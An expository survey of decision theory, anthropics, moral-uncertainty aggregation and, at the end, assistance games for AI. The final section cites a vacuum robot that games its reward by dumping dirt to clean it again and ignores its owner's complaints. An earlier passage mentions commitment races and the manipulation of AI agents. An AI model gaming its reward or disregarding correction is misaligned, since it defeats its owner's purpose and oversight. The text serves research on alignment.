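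Agents who aren't updateless can also share those gains. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai considers a population of mostly updateless agents and a few followers of CDT whom nobody can identify. Suppose a tenth of the population follows CDT and people meet at random to play the £1 game. An updateless agent gives her pound and averages 0.9·3 = £2.70, while a follower of CDT keeps hers and averages £3.70. Giving is still the best policy for the updateless agents as a group, because they would average only £1 if they all kept their money. But no follower of CDT would want to become updateless, which makes it harder to recommend UDT by arguing that its followers do better.

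### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom invented the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment to show what is wrong with SIA. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two universes, one with a trillion observers and one with a trillion trillion trillion. The evidence favours neither, and they are about to run an experiment that will decide between the two. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because, under SIA, the larger universe is a trillion trillion times as likely. He is willing to bet on it at those odds, even against strong experimental evidence.

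Armstrong points out that the argument works only if there are many presumptuous philosophers. If each universe contained exactly one, SIA would favour the larger universe by a factor of a trillion trillion, but any given observer in it would be less likely to be the philosopher by the same factor. These effects would cancel out, so he supposes that the smaller universe contains one philosopher and the larger contains N, where N is a trillion trillion, and that they all decide alike.

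Suppose that each philosopher can pay x for a ticket that is worth £1 if the universe is the larger one. For a total utilitarian, a policy of buying is worth

½·N(1 − x) − ½·x,

which is positive as long as x is below N/(N + 1). He accepts the extreme odds, but no longer because he is nearly certain of anything. He thinks the two universes equally likely and expects to be one of N winners if he is right and the only loser if he is wrong. Armstrong considers this no stranger than any other case of maximising expected utility with very large payoffs.

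A selfish philosopher ignores the other winners. His policy is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, so he pays at most 1/2, which amounts to betting at even odds. If some philosophers are selfish and others altruistic, there is no self-confirming linking between the two groups, because they would choose differently even if both believed their decisions were linked.

The even odds, however, apply only to psychological selfishness. Suppose a physically selfish philosopher is one of the N people who would exist in the larger universe, and each of them is equally likely to be the only person in the smaller one. He loses x in the smaller universe only if he exists there, so the expected value of his policy is ½(1 − x) − ½·x/N. He will pay up to N/(N + 1), like the total utilitarian. This follows from Armstrong's table, although his discussion of the philosopher mentions only one kind of selfishness. A physically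 selfish philosopher cannot explain his bets by the good they do for other people, so his behaviour still looks presumptuous.

### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument, which goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, depends on SSA instead. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and ordinary evidence makes these totals equally likely. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. If you are a random human, you are a thousand times as likely to have a birth rank like yours if the total is 200 billion. Your credence that humanity will end early should therefore rise from 1/2 to 1000/1001. Under SIA, the larger population starts with a thousand times as much weight, which cancels the effect.

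ADT doesn't provide a credence in extinction, so Armstrong turns the argument into a choice between two coupons. Event X has probability p and would ensure humanity's survival. The total population will be Ω if X happens and a smaller number, ω, if it doesn't. An unrelated event Y also has probability p. One coupon pays £1 if X happens, and the other pays £1 if Y happens.

An average utilitarian divides the £1 by the size of the population, so the coupons are worth

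Coupon on X: p/Ω

Coupon on Y: p[p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω].

The second is always larger. With p = 1/2 and the two populations above, it is about 500 times as large. She strongly prefers the coupon on Y because £1 raises the average more in a small population. She therefore chooses as if she thought survival unlikely, although she gives X and Y the same probability. A total utilitarian values both coupons at p and has no preference.

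Armstrong concludes that there is no reason to fear extinction more than the objective probabilities imply. His example shows that a person can bet like a believer in the Doomsday argument without expecting doom, but it doesn't refute someone who accepts SSA as a rule for belief and has no interest in average wellbeing.

### Infinite populations

SSA and SIA both break down if there are infinitely many observers. SIA also fails if every possible world has finitely many observers but their expected number is infinite. Suppose a machine tosses a coin until it lands heads, then creates 2ⁿ identical people if this took n tosses. The world with n tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ and contains 2ⁿ people, so SIA gives every world the same weight. There are infinitely many of these worlds, so no rescaling can make their weights add up to 1.

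Armstrong claims that ADT works exactly as usual with infinitely many observers if the agents' utilities are bounded or if there are finitely many options. The first condition helps in the example, where an average utilitarian considering a coupon for £1 has a utility between −1 and 1 in every world, so she can calculate the expected value of buying it.

The second condition doesn't seem to be enough. Suppose a total utilitarian can give each of infinitely many people either £1 or £2. She has only two options, but both totals are infinite, so she can't rank them unless she has some other way of comparing infinite sums. Similarly, if she bets on behalf of every copy made by the machine above, her expected gain may be infinite or undefined. ADT therefore avoids the problem for agents with bounded utilities, but a total utilitarian, whose choices resemble those of an agent using SIA, has much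 the same trouble as that agent.

### Doing without self-locating probabilities

One objection to ADT is that people need probabilities to predict things as well as to bet. When Beauty wakes up, she may simply want to know how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Armstrong thinks this question has no single answer, because the usual ways of explaining what a probability means give different results. For example, a well-calibrated person who gives something a probability of 1/2 expects to be wrong half the time, but this could mean in half of her estimates or in half of the experiments.

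We can turn her prediction into a decision by scoring it. Suppose that Beauty writes down a probability q for heads whenever she wakes up, and pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if the coin landed heads and q² if it landed tails. If she wants to minimise her expected total penalty, she minimises

½(1 − q)² + ½·2q²,

which gives q = 1/3. If she wants to minimise the average penalty per awakening within an experiment, she drops the factor of 2 and gets q = 1/2. So asking for a prediction doesn't settle the matter, since the best prediction depends on how she counts her errors. A thirder or a halfer can still insist that a belief should fit the evidence, however anyone scores it.

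Agents who follow ADT can still use some probabilities. *Against Self-Location* (2024) distinguishes pure self-locating uncertainty, where the possible positions belong to the same possible world, from a superficial kind, where each belongs to a different world. Someone who wakes up without an alarm and wonders what time it is has the superficial kind, because in each possible world she wakes up at only one time. Someone who doesn't know whether he is Dr Evil or Dr Evil's duplicate has the pure kind, because both exist. An agent following ADT can use ordinary probabilities in the first case, and almost all everyday predictions are like it. The paper acknowledges that the distinction isn't perfectly clean, since nobody knows exactly which possible world she is in.

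Another forum post, *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, gives a reason to doubt that self-locating probabilities work like other probabilities. Under this axiom, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, mixing two options with the same third option should not reverse a preference between them. Suppose that a woman would rather have a piano than a violin. If a coin will decide whether she gets her choice or a piano anyway, she should still choose the piano. The axiom makes sense for ordinary lotteries like this one because only one of the outcomes will happen. But if there is a copy of her in each of two rooms, and one copy gets her choice while the other gets a piano, both outcomes occur. She might then choose a violin so that the two copies can play duets.

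### The starting credences

An updateless agent never revises the credences she uses to compare policies, so a mistake in them can affect her choices for the rest of her life. In counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor, she should pay if her original credence in tails was above 1/101. Two agents who see heads and are certain of it will therefore act differently if one began with a 2 per cent credence in tails and the other with 0.5 per cent.

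*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) makes the cost easier to see. A week after the agent pays, Omega asks her to pay again over the same coin toss. Her original credences are still even, so the calculation is the same and she should pay. If Omega returns every week for a year, she will pay $5,200 over a coin that she knew, before the first payment, had landed heads.

An agent's original credences may also omit a relevant possibility because she has never thought of it. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in July 2023, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that when she becomes aware of such a possibility, she should revise her original credences to include it and then reconsider her policy, still without updating on what she has observed.

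Suppose the agent paying Omega realises that it might instead reward people who would refuse. If she would have thought this as likely as Omega rewarding people who would pay, had it occurred to her at the start, then paying and refusing are now equally likely to be rewarded. Paying still costs her $100 after heads, so she should stop paying. But seeing again that the coin landed heads doesn't change her policy.

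Macé and his co-authors are concerned about commitment races between advanced AI systems. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver visibly commits to going straight, the other's best choice is to swerve, so both are under pressure to commit before thinking much. An open-minded agent can think first and change her plan if she discovers something she had overlooked. However, she has to decide what credence she would have given to an idea she had never had, and an opponent might try to manipulate her by choosing which possibilities to bring to her attention.

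### Acting against what one knows

Even with good starting credences, an updateless agent sometimes does things that she knows will make her worse off. In 2019, William MacAskill used an extreme example against FDT. An agent must take one of two boxes, and taking the right-hand one costs $100. A predictor who makes one mistake in a trillion trillion put a bomb in the left-hand box if he expected her to take the right-hand one, and left it empty otherwise. The agent can see that the bomb is there. A policy of taking the left-hand box, judged in advance, saves $100 and carries almost no risk, so an agent following FDT takes it and dies.

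A defender can say that the person choosing was almost certain never to face this situation, and that people with her policy nearly always save $100. Most people would still take the right-hand box in her place, because a better average across other cases doesn't help someone already in this one.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating such verdicts as cooperation with one's past self, which need not be part of decision theory. The recommendations stay the same but become less counterintuitive. Paying Omega is then like keeping an expensive promise when breaking it would have no consequences. This works well for agents who did commit themselves, but it is less convincing for someone who never thought about bombs or predictors, since she never made the promise and only would have made it if she had considered the case.

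Another dispute is whether a rational plan must be one that a rational agent will carry out. Schwarz calls a plan choosable if it would be rational to pick it from a list of complete plans, and implementable if the agent could rationally follow it at every stage. He finds that an attractive form of CDT makes some plans choosable but not implementable. Supporters of UDT regard this as a defect in CDT. A follower of CDT can reply that planning in advance and acting later are different decisions, and that she would gladly bind herself to the plan if she could.

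### What it means to be selfish

ADT's two prices for selfish agents are awkward because a selfish person who wakes up in the incubator may not know whether her selfishness is physical or psychological. Armstrong says that selfishness is harder to define than altruism. Even a selfish agent has to care about some future version of herself, or she would have no reason to make decisions, and the theory doesn't specify which versions count. He thinks we should work out what personal identity means for an agent from her preferences, rather than the reverse.

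Psychological selfishness is also a less natural attitude than it sounds. Armstrong notes that it is equivalent to an even mixture of total utilitarianism and the attitude of "Sleeping Anti-Beauty", whose two copies after tails each gain what the other loses. After tails, the coupons are worth 2 − 2x under total utilitarianism and 0 under Anti-Beauty's attitude. The average is 1 − x, as in the table.

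Armstrong concludes that selfishness is also unstable, because agents who can change their definition of it will have a reason to do so. Suppose a machine will copy a woman tonight, and the copies will then play the £1 game. This evening, she wants both copies to give, because each will then have £3. Tomorrow, each copy will want to keep her own pound. If the woman could change her values before the copying, she would make the copies care about each other.

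Dai reaches a similar conclusion in his later post but regards it as an unsolved problem. UDT avoids the instability by assuming that agents have no preferences about which copy they are, although humans apparently do. He also notes that UDT turns the disagreement between rival approaches to anthropic reasoning into a difference in preferences. He doubts that this is right, and asks where those preferences would come from if it is. The woman about to enter the copying machine can at least consult the values she has this evening, but a person just created by the incubator has no earlier self to consult. If that person is selfish, ADT doesn't determine whether she should pay 60p for the coupon.

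## Common scales and bargaining between rival utility functions, 2013 to 2026

Averaging over rival moral theories, or any rival utility functions, requires an exchange rate between their units, which the theories seldom supply. Philosophers have tried to solve this problem in two ways. Normalisation rescales every function by the same rule so that we can add them. In bargaining, each function has an imagined representative, and the choice is whatever the representatives would agree on, which doesn't require a common unit.

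Lockhart proposed range normalisation in his 2000 book. For each decision, he counted the best option as equally good by every theory and the worst as equally bad, which amounts to dividing each theory's scores by the gap between its highest and lowest. Sepielli objected in 2013 that the rule was arbitrary, since we could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average one.

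### Equal variance

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) that some rules are better than others. They judge a rule by whether it gives theories an "equal say", meaning that two theories in which an agent has the same credence should have the same influence over what she does. They favour variance normalisation, which divides a theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from their mean. If a theory gives n options the scores x₁, …, xₙ, with mean m, the standard deviation is

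σ = √[((x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²)/n].

In the earlier table, options A, B and C score 10, 8 and 0 under theory 1, and 0, 8 and 10 under theory 2. Each theory's scores have a standard deviation of about 4.32. Dividing the scores by 4.32 and weighting them by the credences of 0.6 and 0.4 gives totals of 1.39 for A, 1.85 for B and 0.93 for C, so the agent chooses B. Multiplying theory 2's scores by 100 made C win under the plain average, but it has no effect here because it also multiplies their standard deviation by 100.

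The rule also applies to the woman with three job offers. Her Career scores have a standard deviation of 4.11 and her Family scores have a standard deviation of 1.70, so a point of Family counts as much as 2.4 points of Career. If she has equal credence in the two functions, then under the rule she should take the post two hours away.

### The case for variance

Range normalisation depends only on a theory's two most extreme scores. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors imagine a woman with 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism on which value ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. If the theories are normalised across all the options she might ever face, lying is as bad according to the ban as going from the best possible world to the worst is according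 to utilitarianism. She therefore mustn't lie, even if her credence in the ban is only one in a hundred million.

Variance normalisation reduces this effect. The ban classes nearly all options as either permissible or forbidden, so its standard deviation is large relative to its range. The limited utilitarianism puts most options close together and only a few near the extremes, so its standard deviation is small relative to its range. Equalising the standard deviations therefore enlarges the ordinary differences between options on the utilitarian view.

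Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also give two mathematical arguments. In one, they treat a theory as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. Theory 1 is the point (10, 8, 0). A theory that is indifferent between all the options has equal coordinates and no influence on the decision. The nearest such point to theory 1 is (6, 6, 6), at a distance of √56. With n options, this distance is always √n times the standard deviation of the theory's coordinates, so giving every theory the same variance puts them all equally far from indifference.

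The result depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the differences along each coordinate instead of measuring in a straight line, the same argument supports equalising the average distance from the median score. If we count only the largest difference, the argument supports range normalisation. The three philosophers concede that straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure.

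Their other argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about the agent's present credences and move a tiny amount of credence to theory T. The chance that this reverses the order of any two options is proportional to the difference in their value according to T, because a larger difference shifts the totals further. If the order does reverse, the gain according to T is that same difference, so the expected gain is proportional to the difference squared. The average squared difference over all pairs is twice the variance of T's values. Equalising the variance therefore gives every theory the same expected gain from a little extra credence. If we counted only the chance of a reversal, we would equalise the average difference between options instead.

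Variance normalisation is the only rule that both arguments can support, and the three philosophers tentatively prefer it for this reason. But both arguments assume equal say, which is open to doubt. A critic can reply that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, and that some theories have more at stake. Utilitarians who count only humans and utilitarians who count all animals agree about the value of helping a human, so their theories already seem to share a unit, which equalising the variances would override. The three philosophers disagree with one another about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare, or only on how to act when nothing else settles the matter.

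### An option nobody wants

Suppose we add to the table an option D that scores −100 under theory 1 and 5 under theory 2. B is better than D under both theories, so it seems D should make no difference.

| Option | Theory 1 (credence 0.6) | Theory 2 (credence 0.4) | Normalised total without D | Normalised total with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.13 |
| B | 8 | 8 | **1.85** | 0.95 |
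| C | 0 | 10 | 0.93 | **1.06** |
| D | −100 | 5 | | −0.77 |

With D in the set, theory 1's standard deviation rises from 4.32 to about 46.1 and theory 2's falls to about 3.8. A point of theory 2 now counts as much as about 12 points of theory 1. C overtakes B when this figure passes 6, so the agent switches from B to C. The mere availability of a terrible option has made theory 1's differences between A, B and C count for little. Range normalisation has the same problem, since the ranges are now 110 and 10. So do the other measures of spread that the 2020 paper considers.

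Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a more realistic case in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019). Abdullah awards grants and is unsure whether animals have moral status. He has three serious applications and a fourth from researchers who want to study migraine by injecting rats with a huge number of randomly chosen chemicals. Surely he should choose among the first three as if the fourth had never arrived.

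They suggest measuring the spread only over the Pareto frontier, the options for which no alternative is at least as good by every theory and better by at least one. This excludes D, and the agent returns to B. The repair helps less if D scores 11 by theory 2 instead of 5. D is then theory 2's best option and belongs on the frontier, so its presence again moves the agent from B to C. She still wouldn't choose D, though one could argue that an option with some support is no longer irrelevant.

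Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prefer a broad normalisation, which sets the scale once across all the decisions an agent might face, weighted by how likely she thought each was before she had any evidence. Adding D to one decision then doesn't change the scale. A broad normalisation also lets the stakes differ between theories, so whether to tell a small lie can be a major decision for a Kantian and a minor one for a utilitarian. A narrow normalisation sets a new scale for each decision, which gives both theories the same stakes every time.

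Narrow rules can also lead to cyclic choices. With two options, rescaling preserves only which option each theory ranks higher, so the agent picks the one favoured by theories with more total credence. Three such choices can form a cycle, as under My Favourite Option.

A broad scale is hard to use because the agent would have to know roughly where each theory ranks her present options among all the options she could ever have had. The 2020 paper accepts this difficulty because it aims to say which choices are correct and leaves open how people should try to make them. Even so, somebody has to decide which conceivable decisions to include and how much weight to give each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the answer should not depend on whether the list of all possible options includes some that nobody would choose, but on a broad scale it still can.

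### Two envelopes

Another way to find a common scale is to assume that every theory values some one thing equally. This leads to a version of the two-envelope puzzle, in which one envelope holds twice as much money as another and you have one of them. If yours holds £x, the other seems equally likely to hold £2x or £½x, which averages £1.25x, so it seems you should swap. But by the same reasoning you should then swap back. The mistake is to let x stand for the smaller sum in one half of the calculation and the larger sum in the other. If the envelopes hold £10 and £20, swapping is equally likely to gain £10 or lose £10.

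The essayist Brian Tomasik pointed out that uncertainty about moral weights creates a similar problem. Suppose a donor can spare one person a painful illness or twenty hens a similar one. She thinks a hen's suffering is equally likely to count half as much as a person's or a fiftieth as much.

| | Person's suffering fixed at 1 | Hen's suffering fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of helping the person | 1 | ½·2 + ½·50 = 26 |
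| Average value of helping one hen | ½·½ + ½·1/50 = 0.26 | 1 |
| Average value of helping twenty hens | **5.2** | 20 |
| Better choice | Hens | Person |

Her credences are the same in both columns. If r is the value of a hen relative to a person, the first column uses the average of r and the second uses the average of 1/r. Whenever r is uncertain, the average of 1/r is larger than 1 divided by the average of r. In this example, the advice conflicts for any number of hens from 4 to 25. Each column gives more influence to the theory on which the creature not used as the unit matters more. Alice's choice between dinners and a child's protection reversed for the same reason.

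With money, pounds provide a third unit that settles the matter. The donor has something similar if her doubt is about facts. She may know what her own pain is like but not how strongly hens feel theirs, so it makes sense to hold the person's suffering fixed. Michael St Jules argued for this in 2024, reasoning that people understand the value of welfare through their own experience. The argument is weaker if she knows what hens feel but doubts whether it matters morally, because the theories may then differ about people as well.

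The choice of fixed point can determine whether total or average utilitarianism dominates. Counting a unit of each the same makes the two views agree about worlds with one inhabitant, and the total view then dominates. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord note that if we make them agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants instead, the average view will decide almost every real choice that affects population size.

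Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, considers how to merge many people's objectives into one for an AI system, such as a program that matches kidney donors with patients. Asking people how much it is worth to save a given type of patient is unhelpful, because it isn't clear what units they should answer in. He would instead ask for relative judgments, for example that saving 100 patients of one type is as valuable as saving 103 of another.

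Relative judgments still have to be combined, and averaging them brings back the two-envelope problem. Taking their geometric mean avoids the reversal. In the donor's case, √(½ × 1/50) = 1/10, so a hen counts a tenth as much as a person whether we hold the value of a hen or a person fixed. But the geometric mean is not an expected value, and it gives hens no weight if the donor has any credence that they don't matter at all, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

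### A parliament of theories

In a 2019 forum post, Armstrong interpreted normalisation rules in terms of how much of a theory's utility its supporter would give up to make a decision herself. Range normalisation measures what she would give up to take the decision away from her worst enemy. Equalising the gap between the best option and the average measures what she would give up to take it away from somebody choosing at random. On this reading, the right scale depends on who would otherwise decide, which is also a central question in bargaining.

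Bostrom suggested in 2009 that a morally uncertain person should imagine a parliament. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) describe it, the competing moral theories function like delegates, with seats in proportion to her credence in each theory. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what they decide.

In a parliament of 100 for the original table, theory 1 has 60 delegates and theory 2 has 40. If the majority always wins, theory 1's delegates will vote for A without negotiating, and the parliament will make the same choice as My Favourite Theory. Bostrom therefore had the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes in fact wins. They then expect that failing to agree would lead to A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4, which is worth 6 by theory 1 and 4 by theory 2. B is worth 8 by both,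 so they all vote for B. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the proposal in 2021. When there are several issues, delegates can also trade votes, giving way on issues that are minor by their own theory in return for support on major ones.

The parliamentary model is incomplete when several agreements would each be better for every delegate than no agreement. The delegates will favour different agreements, and the model needs some account of which one they would reach.

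### Nash's formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt fill this gap with a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for bargaining between people. They adapt it so that a theory's bargaining strength depends on the agent's credence in it. Let d₁ and d₂ be the values, by each theory, of whatever would happen without an agreement. This is called the disagreement point. Among the options that are at least as good as the disagreement point by every theory, the agent chooses the one with the largest value of

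(u₁(A) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(A) − d₂)^p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are her credences. She may also choose a lottery over options, using its expected utility by each theory.

Suppose failure to agree gives each theory its worst score in the original table, so that d₁ = d₂ = 0. A and C each score 0 on one theory, so their products are 0. B's product is 8^0.6 × 8^0.4 = 8, and no lottery has a higher product. Multiplying theory 2's scores by 100 multiplies every product by 100^0.4, so the ranking stays the same. Splitting a theory into two identical versions also leaves the ranking unchanged, because their exponents add up to the original one. The formula therefore avoids the counting problem that My Favourite Theory has.

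The agent chooses B when her credence in theory 1 is between 0.2 and 0.8. At a credence of 0.9, she should instead toss a fair coin between A and B under the formula, which is worth 9 by theory 1 and 4 by theory 2. If she averaged the table's original scores, she would choose A outright.

Maximising the product is the same as maximising

p₁·log(u₁(A) − d₁) + p₂·log(u₂(A) − d₂),

which explains the formula's resistance to fanaticism. If a theory's stakes are a million times larger, this adds the same constant to every option's score and has no effect on the choice. Suppose there are only two options and each theory favours a different one. If failure to agree would give each theory its worst score, the formula tells the agent to choose at random, picking each option with a probability equal to her credence in the theory that favours it. A theory with 1 per cent of her credence gets its way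 1 per cent of the time.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply this to Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so if she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she may have to spend nearly all her time and money helping them. If she uses bargaining instead, she will usually have to give up much less.

The protection is incomplete, because a theory has a weak bargaining position if failure to agree would be disastrous by its standards. Suppose the likely theory gives the unlikely theory's favourite option a score of 0, the alternative a score of 1, and failure to agree a score of −1,000. By the likely theory, either option is then at least 1,000 better than failure, while the alternative is only 1 better than the unlikely theory's favourite. If failure is no worse than the alternative by the unlikely theory, a credence of just over 0.1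 per cent in that theory is enough for its favourite to be chosen outright.

### Objections to bargaining

When moral theories are modeled as bargaining with each other, someone has to choose the disagreement point, which is the outcome if they fail to agree. Moral theories don't literally negotiate, so no fact settles what that outcome would be, as one does for two people who can't agree on the price of a house.

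The choice of disagreement point affects the answer. If failure to agree gives each theory its worst score among all the options, adding D lowers d₁ from 0 to −100. B's product is then 108^0.6 × 8^0.4, about 38.1, and C's is 100^0.6 × 10^0.4, about 39.8, so the agent switches to C, as she did under variance normalisation. Taking the worst scores from the Pareto frontier alone restores B. So does Bostrom's lottery, because neither theory ranks D first. But if D scores 11 by theory 2, neither repair works. Bargaining and normalisation are therefore about equally vulnerable to extra options, which is also Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's view.

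They think bargaining does worse in two other ways. One concerns the size of the decision. Jenny has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality, and she faces two unrelated choices. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to local homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. The table gives the value of each combination under each theory, with total utilitarianism first.

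| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction | 10, −10 | **9, 9** |
| Fund help for the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If she considers both choices together, the formula selects the combination worth 9 by both theories, which follows each theory on the choice where more is at stake according to that theory. If she considers them one at a time, the two equally credible theories conflict on each choice, and the formula prescribes a coin toss. The two tosses together are worth 0 on average by both theories. She could be sure of avoiding such losses only by treating her whole life as one decision, which is impossible in practice.

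Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that maximising expected choiceworthiness has no direct analogue of this problem, which is true once the scale is fixed. But under a narrow normalisation, each of Jenny's choices would also be a tie if she considered it separately, and the compromise would emerge only if she considered them together. The objection is therefore as much a reason to use a broad scale as a reason to reject bargaining.

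Their other objection is that Nash's formula allows compromise but doesn't capture why people want it. James wants to divide his donations between poverty and animal welfare because he is unsure how the two compare. If each pound does as much good as the last, averaging requires him to give everything to one cause, unless the two come out exactly equal. Nash's formula lets him split the money, which many donors feel they should do. However, it rates tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winning cause just as highly, since both plans have the same expected value by each theory. People who want to split their donations are rarely content with a coin toss.

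In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant start from the intuition that a donor should split her money in proportion to her credences, and they report that some philanthropists already do something like this. In *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022), the imaginary negotiators receive actual shares of the agent's resources. This gives them a natural disagreement point, because each can spend its own share if they fail to agree.

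We can read the original table as three charities competing for £1,000, with scores in hundreds of pounds' worth of good. If the negotiators act separately, one gives £600 to A and the other gives £400 to C, which produces £600 worth of good by theory 1 and £400 worth by theory 2. If they compromise by pooling their money and giving it to B, they produce £800 worth by each theory, without tossing a coin. The negotiators' shares are less clear when a decision isn't about money or time, as with Jenny's choice between killing and letting die.

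Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining, and that the most plausible reason to favor bargaining instead is its resistance to fanaticism. Rethink Priorities' *we should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* argues that different methods for handling moral uncertainty lead to very different choices of cause, even when the donor's beliefs stay the same. It also argues that for a donor who spreads her credence over many theories, the method may matter more than the theories.

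### Agents that act under moral uncertainty

In 2021 Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman built such rules into reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn from numerical rewards by trial and error. They tested them on small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else. In one design, a voter for each theory learned how to spend a limited budget of votes over a series of decisions. The voters learned to bid against each other, which left the agent insensitive to stakes and prone to miss compromises. A design that used variance normalisation to set the votes handled both problems better, though any rule of this type can react to an unwanted option like D.

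*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) avoids using a common unit. The people responsible for the system rank the moral theories, with ties allowed, instead of giving them credences. The planner then evaluates each action in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome gives reason to regret an action if it violates a theory that another action could have respected and was less likely to violate. The planner prefers the action least likely to lead to regret. For example, suppose a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has an even chance of saving lives. It would regret making the beauty product because it missed the chance to save lives, but it would not regret failed research because the risk was reasonable.

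Kolker and colleagues validate the planner on a standard dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will get more in two hours. If he waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour, so he survives with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If he takes his neighbour Carla's insulin without permission, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, a 15 per cent chance that only he dies, a 15 per cent chance that only she dies, and a 10 per cent chance that both die. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 if he steals and 0.84 if he waits.

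Suppose one theory counts deaths and another forbids theft. If they rank equally, stealing is certain to lead to regret, because every outcome violates the ban. Waiting leads to regret only if Hal dies, which has a probability of 0.84, so a simple application of the rule has him wait. If the theory that counts deaths ranks higher, he steals. The ranking acts as a very coarse exchange rate, since a lower-ranked theory can't prevail however much is at stake. The planner also never randomises, partly because Kolker and colleagues think that chance arguably has no place in ethical decisions, so it couldn't carry out the coin tosses that Nash's formula sometimes selects.

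*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) keeps credences but lets them change with the situation and the action. In its example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient. The country is under blockade, so the insulin might save dozens of people, but the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict how long the blockade will last. The public's credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty to rescue people in immediate danger.

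Because its utilitarian forecast about the insulin is unreliable, the robot multiplies its credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 when it evaluates the left-hand room. It then rescales the credences to add up to 1, which gives 0.06/(0.06 + 0.4), or about 0.13, for utilitarianism. A more cautious method, which takes the smaller of 0.1 and 0.6 before rescaling, gives 0.2. The robot's credences for the right-hand room don't change, since it can easily predict that going there will save one person.

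In the worked example, saving the insulin is worth 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under duty, and saving the patient is worth 0 and 3. With the cautious method, saving the insulin scores 0.2 and saving the patient scores 0.4·3 = 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would also do so with the original credences, because saving the insulin then scores only 0.6.

The main result is a proof that the method can violate the weak Pareto principle, which says that if every theory ranks one action above another, the agent should too. Suppose act utilitarianism scores the left-hand room 1 and the right-hand room 0, and another form of utilitarianism scores them 4 and 3, so the left-hand room is better on both theories. If the robot's credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left-hand room but 0.13 and 0.87 for the right-hand one, the credence-weighted totals are 2.2 and 2.61, and the robot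 chooses the right-hand room.

Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox. In a well-known case at Berkeley, women had the higher admission rate in most of the largest departments, but the university admitted men at a higher rate overall, largely because women were more likely to apply to the departments hardest to get into. They conclude that the violation shows the limits of methods that ignore context.

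The choice of zero point can instead explain the robot's decision. Because the weights differ between actions, moving the zero can change the ranking, as it could for the woman whose move abroad might affect what she cares about. If we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's scores, they become 1 and 0, which represent the same preferences. The left-hand room then totals 1 and the right-hand room 0, so the robot goes left. When credences vary by action, the theories' scores therefore need a common zero as well as a common unit, and neither variance normalisation nor the robot's forecasts give a reason for choosing a particular zero.

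## Machines that learn their objective, 2016 to 2026

The program that advised women on prenatal tests asked its questions before making its recommendation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed AI systems that act while still learning what people want. Such a system aims to satisfy a person's preferences but is uncertain what they are, and it treats the person's behaviour as evidence about them.

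The proposal that machines learn their objective responds to the difficulty of stating one correctly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns a reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. A robot that is certain of this objective has no reason to change its behavior when its owner complains.

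### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors, who include Russell, turned the proposal into a game for two players, a human and a robot. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and later writers usually call it an assistance game. At the start, chance draws a parameter θ, which stands for the human's preferences, from a probability distribution that both players know. Only the human sees the result. At each step t, both players observe the state of the world, sₜ, and choose their actions, aᴴₜ and aᴿₜ. Both then receive the same reward,

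rₜ = R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ),

and see what the other did. The probability of each possible next state depends on the present state and the two actions. The players try to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

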